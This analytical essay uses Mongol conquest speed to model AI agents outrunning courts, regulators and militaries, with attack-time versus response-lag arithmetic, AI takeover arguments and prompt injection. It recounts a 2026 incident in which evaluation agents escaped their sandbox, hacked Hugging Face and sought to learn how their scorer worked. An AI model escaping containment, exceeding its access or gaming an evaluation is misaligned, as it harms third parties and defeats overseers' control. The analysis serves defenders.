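# Mongol operational speed as a model for AI agents that outpace human institutions

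## What made Mongol armies fast, and what is being compared

The Mongol Empire began in 1206, when Temüjin united the nomads of the eastern steppe and took the title Genghis Khan. Over the next thirty-five years, his armies and then those of his son Ögedei destroyed the Jin dynasty in northern China, overran the Khwarazmian Empire in Central Asia and Iran, subdued most of the principalities of Rus' and entered Poland and Hungary. Many of these opponents were richer and far more populous. Historians credit the victories to discipline, borrowed siege engineering, terror and good intelligence, but speed is a theme in most of their accounts. Mongol forces tended to arrive before their opponents had gathered an army.

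An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, a browser or other software. It can take many of those steps faster than a person could read a log of them, while courts, regulators and armed forces mostly move at the pace of people. The speed that matters for both Mongol armies and AI agents is tempo, meaning speed of action relative to an opponent's speed of response. A rider who covers 100 kilometres a day has a high tempo against a kingdom that needs weeks to muster its army, but a low one against an equally fast rider.

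Two durations settle the matter. Attack time is the total time of all the steps that an attack must take one after another. Response lag runs from the start of the attack until a countermeasure takes effect:

response lag = detection + attribution + decision + execution

Attribution here means working out who or what is responsible. When attack time is shorter than response lag, the attack finishes before the response can stop it.

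### Four parts of Mongol speed

Each Mongol soldier brought spare horses, or remounts, so that tired animals could travel without a load. The historian Smith, in *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire*, says each man needed five ponies, ridden on successive days so that each rested four days in five. Gürer (2024), in *Mongol Military Strategies Regarding the Campaign against the Hungarian Kingdom*, also gives five, while Cambridge Blog (2009) gives at least three remounts, or at least four horses in total. These similar figures are all estimates. Gürer, citing an earlier book, adds that a mounted soldier could cover about 965 kilometres in nine days, or roughly 107 a day. An army with siege engines and captives surely averaged less.

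According to Cambridge Blog, the Mongols also milked and slaughtered their horses for food as they travelled and had no cumbersome supply train. They supplemented this diet with hunting and with grain from settled peoples. Historians call it foraging when men and animals live off the land they cross. Foraging spared commanders the wait for wagons but made them dependent on pasture. Smith estimates that Genghis Khan's army had some 105,000 men by 1211. At five ponies each, they would have had more than half a million animals to graze.

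The empire sent messages through the yam, a chain of relay stations where official travellers got fresh horses, food and a bed. Shim traces a rudimentary form to Genghis Khan's time. Kim (2022), in *The Postal Relay System in Western Asia under the Mongol Rule*, dates the organised system to about 1229 and counts thirty-seven stations between the capital, Karakorum, and northern China, roughly one every thirty kilometres. Marco Polo famously reported that urgent couriers covered 250 miles a day. Pow (2020), in *Conquest and Withdrawal*, argues against applying that figure to the western steppe of the 1240s, because Polo was describing China under Kublai Khan, decades later, which had a large population to staff the stations. According to the official Chinese history of the dynasty, urgent relay riders took more than 200 days to travel from Beijing to the Mongol lands in the far west. Even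 a well-built network could be overloaded, as in Iran, where so many officials sent envoys on private business that, by the account of the minister Rashid al-Din, five thousand horses at every station would not have been enough.

The third source of speed was command. Genghis Khan organised his men in units of ten, a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand, each with its own commander. Gürer describes campaigns that ran on a strict timetable, with columns approaching from several directions. A column commander who already knew where to be, and when, did not have to send back for orders. The great ring hunts, in which riders spread over several miles and then closed in on the game, gave the men practice in acting together. Pow suggests, however, that the division into columns partly followed the four branches of Genghis Khan's family, and that it may have served to share out plunder and keep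 quarrelling princes apart.

Surprise is harder to measure. Mongol spies travelled as merchants, and an Arabic account that Pow summarises describes forces that hid their intentions, then rushed a place before its people could muster. HistoryNet quotes Master Roger, an Italian churchman whom the Mongols captured in Hungary, as writing that they pulled back four or five days' distance the year before the invasion. He wrote that they left the borderlands untouched to save the fodder for their return and to keep news from reaching the Hungarians.

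### The invasion of Hungary, 1241–42

The Hungarian campaign shows all four at work and where they stopped being enough. Kyiv fell on 6 December 1240. *The Mongol Invasion of Hungary in 1241–1242* (Sebők, 2024) recounts that King Béla IV of Hungary took the threat seriously and ordered his men to block the Carpathian passes with felled trees. Béla had also taken in the Cumans, steppe nomads fleeing the Mongols, who could have given him cavalry like the Mongols' own. Hungarians suspected them of spying and killed their khan, and the Cumans left for the Balkans, plundering as they went.

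The Mongols came by several routes at once. One wing crossed Poland and beat a Polish-German army at Legnica on 9 April 1241. Others came through Transylvania. Genghis Khan's grandson Batu led the main force with the veteran general Sübedei, who had planned the campaign. They broke through the Verecke Pass in the north-east on 12 March. The Hungarian commander at the pass galloped day and night to bring the news to Pest, and arrived three days later, only shortly before the first Mongol skirmishers.

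Béla marched east with an army that Sebők puts at no more than 20,000 to 25,000 men and camped by the Sajó River, near Muhi. On the night of 10 April his best troops drove a Mongol advance party back across the bridge. The Mongols brought up seven siege engines, cleared the bridgehead and crossed, while another force forded the river. By morning they were attacking the camp. The fighting was so close that Batu considered withdrawing, but Sübedei talked him out of it. The Mongols then left an apparent escape route open and killed the Hungarians who took it. The king escaped, but Sebők gives about 10,000 Hungarian dead as a balanced estimate.

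Thirty days after the Mongols came through the Verecke Pass, the Hungarian royal army had been destroyed and no foreign relief had arrived. This is about as clear a medieval example as there is of an attack succeeding before the response could arrive.

But the Mongols then stopped at the Danube for about nine months. Sebők attributes the halt to tired troops, a difficult river, intact Hungarian forces on the far bank, and unexpectedly strong local resistance. The Mongols crossed on the ice in January 1242 and chased Béla to the Adriatic coast, where he took refuge on an island. The citadel of Esztergom held out against thirty siege engines. The whole army left in the spring, and Hungary later rebuilt its defences.

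Historians disagree about why the army withdrew. The textbook explanation is that Ögedei had died on 11 December 1241 and the princes had to go home to choose a successor. Sebők doubts this because the election did not take place until 1246 and Batu did not attend. Pow doubts that the news could have arrived in time, because a messenger had at most 110 days, in winter, and the travel times of the friar William of Rubruck suggest a journey of about 174. A friar would travel more slowly than an express courier, so the comparison is loose, but the Chinese figure for urgent riding also supports Pow's doubt. Other historians blame exhausted pasture, fortifications or unrest in the half-conquered lands behind the army. The cause matters here because a death in the ruling family would make the withdrawal an accident, whereas fortifications, poor pasture and overstretch are limits on what speed can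 achieve.

### AI agents and three institutions

In the modern case, the attacker is one or more AI agents, either directed by a person or pursuing a goal that nobody gave them. Some steps of such an attack run at the speed of software. Others are physical bottlenecks, meaning steps that faster thinking cannot shorten because their duration depends on matter, energy, machines or living things.

In this comparison, courts, regulators and militaries take the place of Béla's kingdom. Courts can order someone to stop or to pay, but usually only after somebody has brought a case and the other side has had a chance to answer. Regulators write rules, investigate and impose penalties. Militaries can use force at short notice if they know whom to use it against and have authority to act. All three have a response lag made of the same four parts, in very different proportions. They can shorten the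 decision part through standing authority, which is permission given in advance to act when stated conditions are met.

The comparison between Mongol warfare and AI agents is an inference from two separate bodies of work, one on Mongol history and one on AI. The best-known argument that uses conquest to reason about AI is based on other conquerors.

### Why anyone argues about AI from conquest

Nobody can study a past case of an AI system seizing power, so people who wonder whether a weak newcomer could do it look at human newcomers. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from such cases most directly. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described the simple model he was arguing against, in which an AI system starts in some laboratory with few resources and so would need god-like intelligence or technology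 to beat the rest of the world.

1. Small forces have sometimes conquered very large regions within a few years.
2. They had a minuscule share of the world's resources, technology and cunning that were better but not hugely better, little knowledge of the places they invaded, and bitter divisions among themselves.
3. The cases sit too close together in time and place for luck or individual genius to explain them.
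4. An AI system could plausibly have advantages of that modest size.
5. So takeover by a small AI system, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people often suppose.

Kokotajlo supports the first premise with three examples. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with a thousand or so Portuguese, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. For the second premise, Kokotajlo points out that Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did in several battles, and that Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo, who admits he is not an expert, guesses that the deciding factor was the invaders' experience of this kind of conquest, which the defenders lacked.

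In the talk, he describes takeover as a mostly political process of convincing people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next fight. Cortés made his last assault on the capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. For AI, this suggests a human faction whose AI advisers end up in charge, more than a war between robots and humans.

Readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was a major cause of the conquests. Smallpox reached the Inca Empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war Pizarro encountered. It also struck the Aztecs before their capital fell. If epidemics broke these empires, the conquests are weak evidence of what a modest edge in technology or cunning can do.

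Kokotajlo replied that Afonso won without any help from plague. He also argued that even if disease cut the strength of the American empires by 90 per cent, an invader that seemed able to beat a region 10,000 times its size could still beat one 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as surprising. He added a caveat to his post ("In times of chaos & disruption, at least") and later withdrew it after reading what he called three giant history books.

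The main question is whether power shrinks in proportion to population. Barnett thought it shrinks faster, because a state that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command and its harvests, and may hardly be a state any more. That seems right, and it weakens the two American cases more than a factor of ten would. The objection doesn't undermine the Afonso case, but he took ports, not empires. Kokotajlo cites the reading in his withdrawal note without saying what in it changed his mind. The cases still support a useful lesson, that counting soldiers and wealth on each side is a poor way to predict who wins. Kokotajlo himself says that they are suggestive and prove nothing about AI.

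### What the steppe adds

Kokotajlo mentions Genghis Khan only in passing, as one of history's very successful conquerors. The Mongols make a useful fourth case because technology and disease, two of the usual explanations for conquest, account for little of their success. Their technological lead was small. The composite bow and the hardy pony were common across the steppe, and Gürer notes that their siege engineers came from conquered China and the Muslim lands. Sebők can explain the defeat at Muhi without any epidemic. Organisation and tempo therefore deserve more of the credit.

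The Mongol case does not support the claim about small forces, however. By 1211 the Mongols had a state and an army of perhaps 100,000, and they may not have been outnumbered at Muhi. An argument about a single AI system that starts with nothing would need to support that claim with the case of Cortés or omit it.

### When a historical comparison is worth anything

A good comparison carries over a causal relation, which takes more than a resemblance such as horses and copies of a program both being numerous and replaceable. Spare horses sped up the march because riders no longer had to wait for tired ones to recover. An AI counterpart must also remove a delay, and that delay must have been holding up the whole attack. An agent that never sleeps, for example, gains little if its plan depends on a delivery that takes a week.

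The other three parts of Mongol speed need the same treatment. The yam cut the time a message spent on the road, and delegated command cut the number of messages anyone had to wait for, so both shortened attack time. Surprise instead lengthened the defender's time to detection. The causes of the defender's delay also have to match, but they match only loosely. Béla was delayed largely by distance and the need to gather men, while much of a court's delay comes from procedure, which legislators can change in advance.

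The cases are also selected for success, because people remember conquests that succeeded. A list of famous conquerors therefore shows how often winners were fast, but an argument about AI depends on how often fast attackers win, and the two rates can differ enormously. Kokotajlo rejects the charge of cherry-picking and says he found Afonso by predicting that a third such story would exist. But a search for successful conquerors leaves out the ones who failed. When someone at the 2020 talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said Cortés and Pizarro nearly failed in the same way.

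An account of the Mongol record should also include its failures. The Mongols besieged Wrocław in 1241 but did not take it, and they failed to capture the citadel at Esztergom or the Hungarian king, who had fled to an island. The comparison should also include the Cumans, who had the same kind of horses and bows and also travelled without supply wagons, yet lost to the Mongols repeatedly.

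## Decision cycles and what it means to act faster than an opponent

"Fast" can mean four things in this comparison. Speed of movement is how quickly a force covers ground, such as the about 107 kilometres a day that Gürer reports for a Mongol rider. Speed of messages is how quickly news or an order gets from one person to another, which the yam improved. The length of a decision cycle is the time one side needs to notice a change, make sense of it, choose a response and carry it out. Tempo, the fourth meaning, also depends on how quickly the opponent responds, so measuring it requires observing both sides.

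A side can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Hungarian commander who rode from the Verecke Pass to Pest in three days moved quickly, and so did his message. But Hungary's tempo was low because Béla had to gather men after he heard the news. An AI agent might write a program in a minute and then wait all weekend for a person to approve a payment.

### Boyd's loop

The usual theory of decision cycles comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumously published set of his 1987 briefing slides, describes a cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, which he calls the OODA loop. Orientation is working out what the observations mean, and it depends heavily on training and experience.

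Boyd began with dogfights. He wanted an aircraft that could gain and lose energy more quickly than its opponent, so that a pursuer would overshoot. He concluded more generally that to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's decision cycle.

Suppose one side completes a decision cycle in an hour and the other takes four. The slower side observes the situation at noon and acts on it at four o'clock. By then the faster side has acted at one, two and three, so the slower side's move responds to a situation that no longer exists. The same thing happens if the slower side starts again with fresh information.

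Boyd thought the slower side would act late and also lose the ability to form any picture that matched events, so it would overreact to some things and underreact to others. The article *Colonel John Boyd’s Thoughts on Disruption* opens with his description of an adversary who "cannot cope with events/efforts as they unfold". He also saw that a side can gain by slowing its opponent. His slides recommend compressing one's own time while stretching out the adversary's, for instance by hiding or distorting what the adversary observes.

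The Mongols were one of Boyd's examples. He credits them with superior mobility, communications, intelligence and leadership, and asks how an outnumbered army could spread out so widely without losing its columns one by one. His answer is that the Mongols operated inside their opponents' loops. Boyd asserts this in his slides without estimating how long either side's cycle was. The Mongols also may not have been outnumbered at Muhi. But the Hungarian dates support a modest version of his claim, since news from the Verecke Pass reached Pest only shortly before the Mongols did.

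### A test for a single attack

Boyd's theory is about a contest of many rounds, in which the loser's understanding gradually falls apart. A single attack can succeed against an opponent who understands perfectly well what is happening but cannot act in time. Suppose the attack has *n* steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and the steps last *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*ₙ. Call the response lag, from detection through to execution, *L*. The attack succeeds if

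*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ < *L*

Faster movement and faster messages shorten particular steps. The attacker's total time also includes any pauses to interpret information and choose what to do. Tempo is how that total compares with the opponent's.

In an invented example, an attack has 20 steps of 30 minutes each, so it takes 10 hours. It finishes well before a defender who needs three days can respond, but it completes only four steps before a defender who needs two hours responds. If the attack also includes a step that lasts 30 days, perhaps because the attacker has to wait for a piece of equipment, it takes 730 hours, and both defenders respond before it finishes.

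| Attack | Attack time | Against a three-day lag | Against a two-hour lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps of 30 minutes | 10 hours | attack finishes first | response arrives first |
| The same steps, ten times faster | 1 hour | attack finishes first | attack finishes first |
| 20 steps of 30 minutes and a 30-day wait | 730 hours | response arrives first | response arrives first |
| The same, with the 20 steps ten times faster | 721 hours | response arrives first | response arrives first |

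Working ten times faster turns defeat into success in the attack without the wait, but saves about 1 per cent of the total time in the attack with it. Knowing that an agent is ten times faster than a human hacker is therefore not enough to predict whether it will beat a given defender.

The test is crude. It treats the attack as all or nothing, but an intruder who copies files at every step has already taken some of them after two hours. It also assumes that the countermeasure works once it takes effect. And *L* is not fixed, because defenders detect a noisy attack sooner. Still, the test shows that early detection is not enough. A defender who notices an intrusion within a minute but needs a week to decide what to do has a lag of more than a week.

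### What more agents can shorten

One person can run many AI agents at once to shorten the steps of a decision cycle that consist of search. Ten agents can each read a tenth of a pile of documents and finish in a tenth of the time one agent would need.

Suppose eight of the 20 steps in the invented attack are searches, and ten agents cut each search from 30 minutes to three. The attack then takes six hours and 24 minutes instead of ten hours. Even a million agents could not get it below six hours, because the other 12 steps must still happen one after another. The attack would finish within the three-day lag but not within the two-hour one.

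METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, makes much the same distinction in deciding what counts as a long task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

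Ten agents wait 30 days for a delivery just as one does, though they can sometimes save a little time. If the wait does not depend on the earlier steps, one agent can place the order at the start while the others work, which cuts the total from 730 hours to 720. If the length of the wait is uncertain, as when the attacker needs a reply, agents can write to fifty people and use the first answer. Neither method shortens a physical bottleneck such as a chemical reaction.

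### Time horizon and clock speed

To measure an AI agent's time horizon, its best-known measurement, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the agent takes, although readers easily mistake it for a measure of speed.

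METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and look up fewer things. METR does not publish exact working times because these vary too much with the set-up and the company running the model.

Time horizon and clock speed affect the inequality differently. An agent's time horizon affects whether it can complete a step at all, while its clock speed determines how long the step takes. If an agent works four times as fast as an expert, a step that takes the expert eight hours takes the agent two, provided it succeeds. METR has recorded longer horizons in successive models, which widen the range of attacks that agents could carry out. Longer horizons shorten an attack only when an agent takes over a step that a slower human used to do.

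An agent's results on a given task are also more consistent than "50 per cent" suggests. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest. If an attacker's agent consistently fails at a task, retrying quickly doesn't help.

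METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike most work, they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR (2026) notes that most human tasks lasting months require collaboration, and says that speculating about the effects of such long horizons is fraught. A long horizon on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent could manage an attack that depends on winning people over.

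### One slow stage can govern the whole

The 30-day step in the invented attack has a rough counterpart in ordinary software work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI tools. They tracked how developers' output changed after adopting three generations of tools, using similar developers for comparison. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain reached 140 per cent with interactive coding agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents.

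Much less of this resulted in finished products. An MIT Sloan article about the study reports 50 per cent more projects but only 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in the production chain, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 is low. If human effort is held fixed in a standard production function with that elasticity, and the two inputs are given equal weight for illustration, even unlimited AI effort raises output by only about 26 per cent.

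The study measures how much developers produced, not how long each release took from start to finish. A team could release 30 per cent more software without finishing any one release sooner. So the study supports the idea that a chain of steps moves only as fast as its slowest step, but it can't show how long an attack takes.

The coding study also doesn't cover attackers, who may not have a comparable human stage. A company has to ship a product that works for its customers and keeps working, but an attacker can skip the review, tolerate a program that crashes half the time, and has no customers to please. If an attack takes place entirely inside computer systems, it may have no human stage at all, and then the study is a poor guide to it.

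Many other attacks do have slow stages. The attacker may need to recruit an accomplice, open an account, or wait for a delivery or for an employee to open a message. Kokotajlo's picture of takeover, in which each victory brings allies for the next fight, consists largely of persuading people. Attackers can choose their targets, though, and a sensible one would look for a route without slow stages. Defenders can sometimes add one. If a bank holds large transfers for 24 hours, a ten-hour theft takes 34 hours, and a defender who responds within a day can stop it.

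The attacker can also be the slow stage. If a person on the attacking side must approve each of the 20 steps and takes an hour each time, the attack lasts 30 hours instead of ten.

### Mongol commanders and the wait for orders

This problem was worse for Mongol generals, because requests for approval travelled by horse. According to Slappy's *Command and Control Began with Subotai Bahadur, the Thirteenth Century Mongol General* (2010), the columns in Poland and Hungary were at times 400 to 600 miles apart. At Gürer's 107 kilometres a day, a rider needs about six days to cover 400 miles, so a commander in Poland who asked Sübedei for instructions would have waited about 12 days for the answer. Even with a courier twice as fast, he would have waited about six. The battles of Legnica and Muhi were fought within two days of each other, so neither commander could have based his plan on the result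 of the other's battle.

According to Slappy, Sübedei dealt with this by giving mission-type orders, which state the purpose and leave the method to the subordinate. The princes Baidur and Kadan, who led the northern column, had to keep Polish forces from helping Hungary, by whatever means they chose. After they won at Legnica, much of Poland lay open to them, but they turned south to rejoin the main army because they knew Hungary was the objective.

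This kind of freedom requires subordinates who will judge a situation much as their commander would. Slappy describes how the Mongols developed them. Genghis Khan's guard, the *keshik*, grew to 10,000 men and doubled as a school where officers learned a common approach to tactics and strategy. Young princes served alongside experienced generals. Commanders earned promotion through results and lost their units if they could not keep them ready. In the European armies, authority followed social rank, and commanders often fought in the thick of the battle, where they could not see what was happening or respond to it.

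Slappy's student thesis from the US Marine Corps staff college is generous to its hero. Its figure of about 70,000 Hungarian dead at Muhi is seven times Sebők's estimate, so its numbers need caution. Pow suggests that the columns partly reflected family politics, which also makes the design look less deliberate. The strict timetables that Gürer describes are somewhat hard to reconcile with wide freedom of action, but either arrangement would have spared a column commander the 12-day wait.

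Boyd uses German armoured warfare to explain why such delegation helps. Higher levels of command have more events to take in, so their decision cycles are longer. If every decision has to pass through the top commanders, the whole army slows to their pace. He therefore wanted junior commanders to run their own fast cycles within a larger and slower plan.

The counterpart for AI agents is a person who sets a goal and lets the agents choose the steps. The person's slow cycle then runs once, at the beginning, instead of 20 times. In the invented attack, this cuts the total from 30 hours to 11, including one hour of human thought. Copies of one AI model get from their shared training what the Mongols got from years in the guard, though it may be an imperfect substitute. Baidur and Kadan knew when to stop conquering Poland, but an agent that has misread its goal may continue quickly in the wrong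 direction.

### Judgement, and observations that an opponent controls

Military writers disagree about how valuable this speed is. Michael Raska makes the optimistic case in *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (RSIS, Singapore, 2025). He points to Ukraine, where AI systems take seconds to search drone footage that would take people hours, and he expects near-instant, highly autonomous decision cycles within two decades.

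Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, thinks this way of talking gives speed too much credit. A quick decision can be bad, or good but too early. A side that rushes through its own loop may lose track of what the adversary is doing, when it would have done better to wait for the moment of greatest advantage. He also doubts that a model of two pilots in a dogfight applies to whole armies, where many people run interdependent loops of different lengths. He cites a 2020 RAND wargame in which machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation and machines responded worse than people to signals meant to de-escalate.

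His point about timing is good, and the Mongols' crossing of the Danube supports it. They waited for the river to freeze, then crossed on the ice. Some of his other doubts, such as those about image recognition, concern the AI systems of 2021 and are out of date. The argument about judgement doesn't depend on the technology, so it needs a proper answer.

If mistakes only cause delay, speed can make up for a good deal of poor judgement, and the inequality already accounts for this. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p* and the attacker can retry after a failure. A step then takes *t* / *p* on average. With *p* at one half, the ten-hour attack takes 20 hours, which still beats a three-day lag. With *p* at one tenth, it takes 100 hours and loses. An agent that works ten times as fast but succeeds only one time in ten would average ten hours, the same as a slow agent that never errs.

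The trade-off is often worse than that. The fast, careless agent makes about 200 attempts to complete 20 steps, and a defender might notice any of the 180 failures, so the mistakes can shorten *L* as well as lengthen the attack. Some mistakes also can't be fixed by trying again, such as a lie that a victim sees through. Daniels is right about attacks in which errors are visible or permanent, but much less persuasive about attacks in which errors are easy to retry and hidden from the defender.

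In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the computer security specialists Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier raise a different problem. Boyd's pilots could mostly trust what they saw, because physics limited what an enemy could fake. An AI agent reads web pages, documents and the output of other programs, and an adversary may have written any of them. In a prompt injection, the adversary hides instructions there, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An opponent who controls what an agent observes doesn't need to be faster than the agent. Raghavan and Schneier add that a faster loop leaves less time to check anything, and that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

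They wrote mainly about agents that serve honest users, but the argument applies to an attacking agent too. If the agent in the invented attack spends ten minutes at each step verifying what it has seen, the attack grows from ten hours to 13 hours and 20 minutes. If it doesn't check, a defender can mislead it with false files and fake accounts. Copies of one model may all fall for the same trick because they share the same training, a weakness that Sübedei's officers presumably had to a lesser degree. But the defender has to prepare the trick in advance, so the argument weakens the case for speed without overturning it.

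Defenders who automate their response face the same weakness. White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that armed forces are turning Boyd's loop into a straight line from prediction to action. A person sets a confidence threshold in advance, and the system acts when a prediction passes it. This is a form of standing authority, and it can cut the decision part of *L* to almost nothing. Air-defence systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome already work this way against incoming missiles.

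In White's view, commanders lose the feedback that let them notice and correct mistakes. An enemy who can fake the right signals can trigger the automatic response when they choose, and two automated forces could push each other into a crisis before any leader knew of it. White proposes that machines default to a defensive or standby posture when uncertain, and that they need near-certainty to do anything more in an unclear crisis.

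## Surprise and detection

In this comparison, surprise means a long response lag. If a countermeasure takes effect only after the attack has finished, the attacker gains the usual advantage of surprise, even if the defender had good information and months of warning.

A lag can be long for four reasons. The defender may not see the attack, or may see it but not believe it is serious, and either one lengthens the detection part of the lag. The defender may not know who is behind the attack, which lengthens attribution. Or the defender may know all of this and still not act, which lengthens decision and execution.

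Failing to see an attack and failing to believe a warning need different remedies. More scouts or sensors help with the first problem but can worsen the second, because most alarms are false. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 agent runs a day, ten of which do something dangerous. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless runs, which is about 100. The person on duty gets about 109 alerts, of which nine are real. Someone who dismissed every alert would be right about 92 per cent of them but would miss all nine dangerous runs the monitor caught.

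### Hungary's warnings

Hungary had more than three years of warning. The Dominican friar Julian, who travelled towards the Volga in 1237, brought back a letter in which the Mongols urged Béla to submit and ordered him to stop sheltering the Cumans. Large numbers of Cumans then arrived in Hungary with first-hand knowledge of how the Mongols fought. Kyiv fell 96 days before the Mongols broke through the Verecke Pass. Béla's order to block the passes shows that he saw an attack was likely.

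Master Roger writes that many Hungarians laughed off the rumour because they had heard it so often and nothing had come of it. Some thought the bishops had invented it to avoid travelling to Rome for a church council. That theory was foolish, but it is fairly sensible to discount a rumour that has been wrong several times, and the person on duty in the invented example does the same.

The Hungarians mistook the Cumans for spies, although everyone knew who the Mongols were and attribution should have been easy.

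The failure to act probably did the most harm. Béla had no large standing army, so he had to persuade nobles to bring their men, and many of them resented how he had treated them. Roger says some hoped he would lose, so that he would value them more afterwards. Because armies were slow to muster, a king who waited for certainty before calling his up had already lost most of the time he needed.

Béla knew that an attack was coming, but not when or by how many routes, and the Mongols worked to keep him from finding out. Roger describes how they stayed back from the border the year before, which hid from Béla when he would need to muster.

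Hungary's lag was 30 days if measured from the breakthrough at the pass to the defeat at Muhi, and 126 days if measured from the fall of Kyiv. Hungary still had no adequate defence by the time of the battle. A medieval kingdom could not easily keep an army in the field through a winter for an invasion that was only probable. If Béla had believed the threat earlier, he would have had more men at Muhi, but he still would not have known where to put them.

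### The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Nobody had told them to. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the most its models could do. It relied on a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet.

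Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which gives them in UTC. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended. Around the same time, an internal team noticed instances of forbidden access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over an internal service that supplied them with software.

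On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders correctly traced it to the ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, so it continued for another week.

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the internal service. After an alert on 5 July, responders this time found that someone had taken over the service with administrator access, and they shut it down the same day. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 on 6 July with the known weaknesses blocked, and three early attempts to get out through it failed. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand that the agents were exchanging messages, or why that mattered.

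OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

On 9 July they took over a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and used it as a base. The next day they found working Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed. They first got internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and ran their first command on one of the company's machines at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines). They downloaded a private dataset on 12 July and private source code shortly before 01:00 on 13 July. In all, they ran code on 41 production machines.

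Their last recorded action at Hugging Face came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's blog summary of Hugging Face's own account.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it, and said it did not know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

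At 12:03 on 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network, where agents were still breaking into more systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the address of an OpenAI server. Both companies identified the attacker from the match. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

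Press accounts differ slightly about the last few days. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, relays a Reuters report that the two companies first spoke on or around 20 July. That conflicts with the customer enquiry of 17 July, unless Reuters meant the first conversation about OpenAI's role. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not list them.

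The companies and METR also describe the motive differently. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for answers. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, found that within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers. It found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. METR's version seems better supported, and it affects whether the attack counts as a success.

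### One attack and two response lags

Hugging Face and OpenAI faced the same agents with different information, so the inequality needs a separate calculation for each.

| Interval | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| From the first loss of Hugging Face's internal data to the company's countermeasure | about 58 hours | about 8 days 13 hours |
| From the first command on a Hugging Face machine to the company's countermeasure | about 46 hours | about 8 days 1 hour |
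| Attack time, from running code on one machine to administrator access | under 13 hours | under 13 hours |

For Hugging Face, the countermeasure is cutting network access, which happened no later than the agents' last action. For OpenAI, it is stopping the runs, dated to when responders began doing so.

Hugging Face acted far too late to keep the agents from getting administrator access. Halving its lag to 23 hours would not have been enough, because its staff would have had to act before about five o'clock on Sunday morning. They would have had a better chance in the eleven and a half hours between the first data loss and the first command, when the agents could read some internal information but did not yet control anything.

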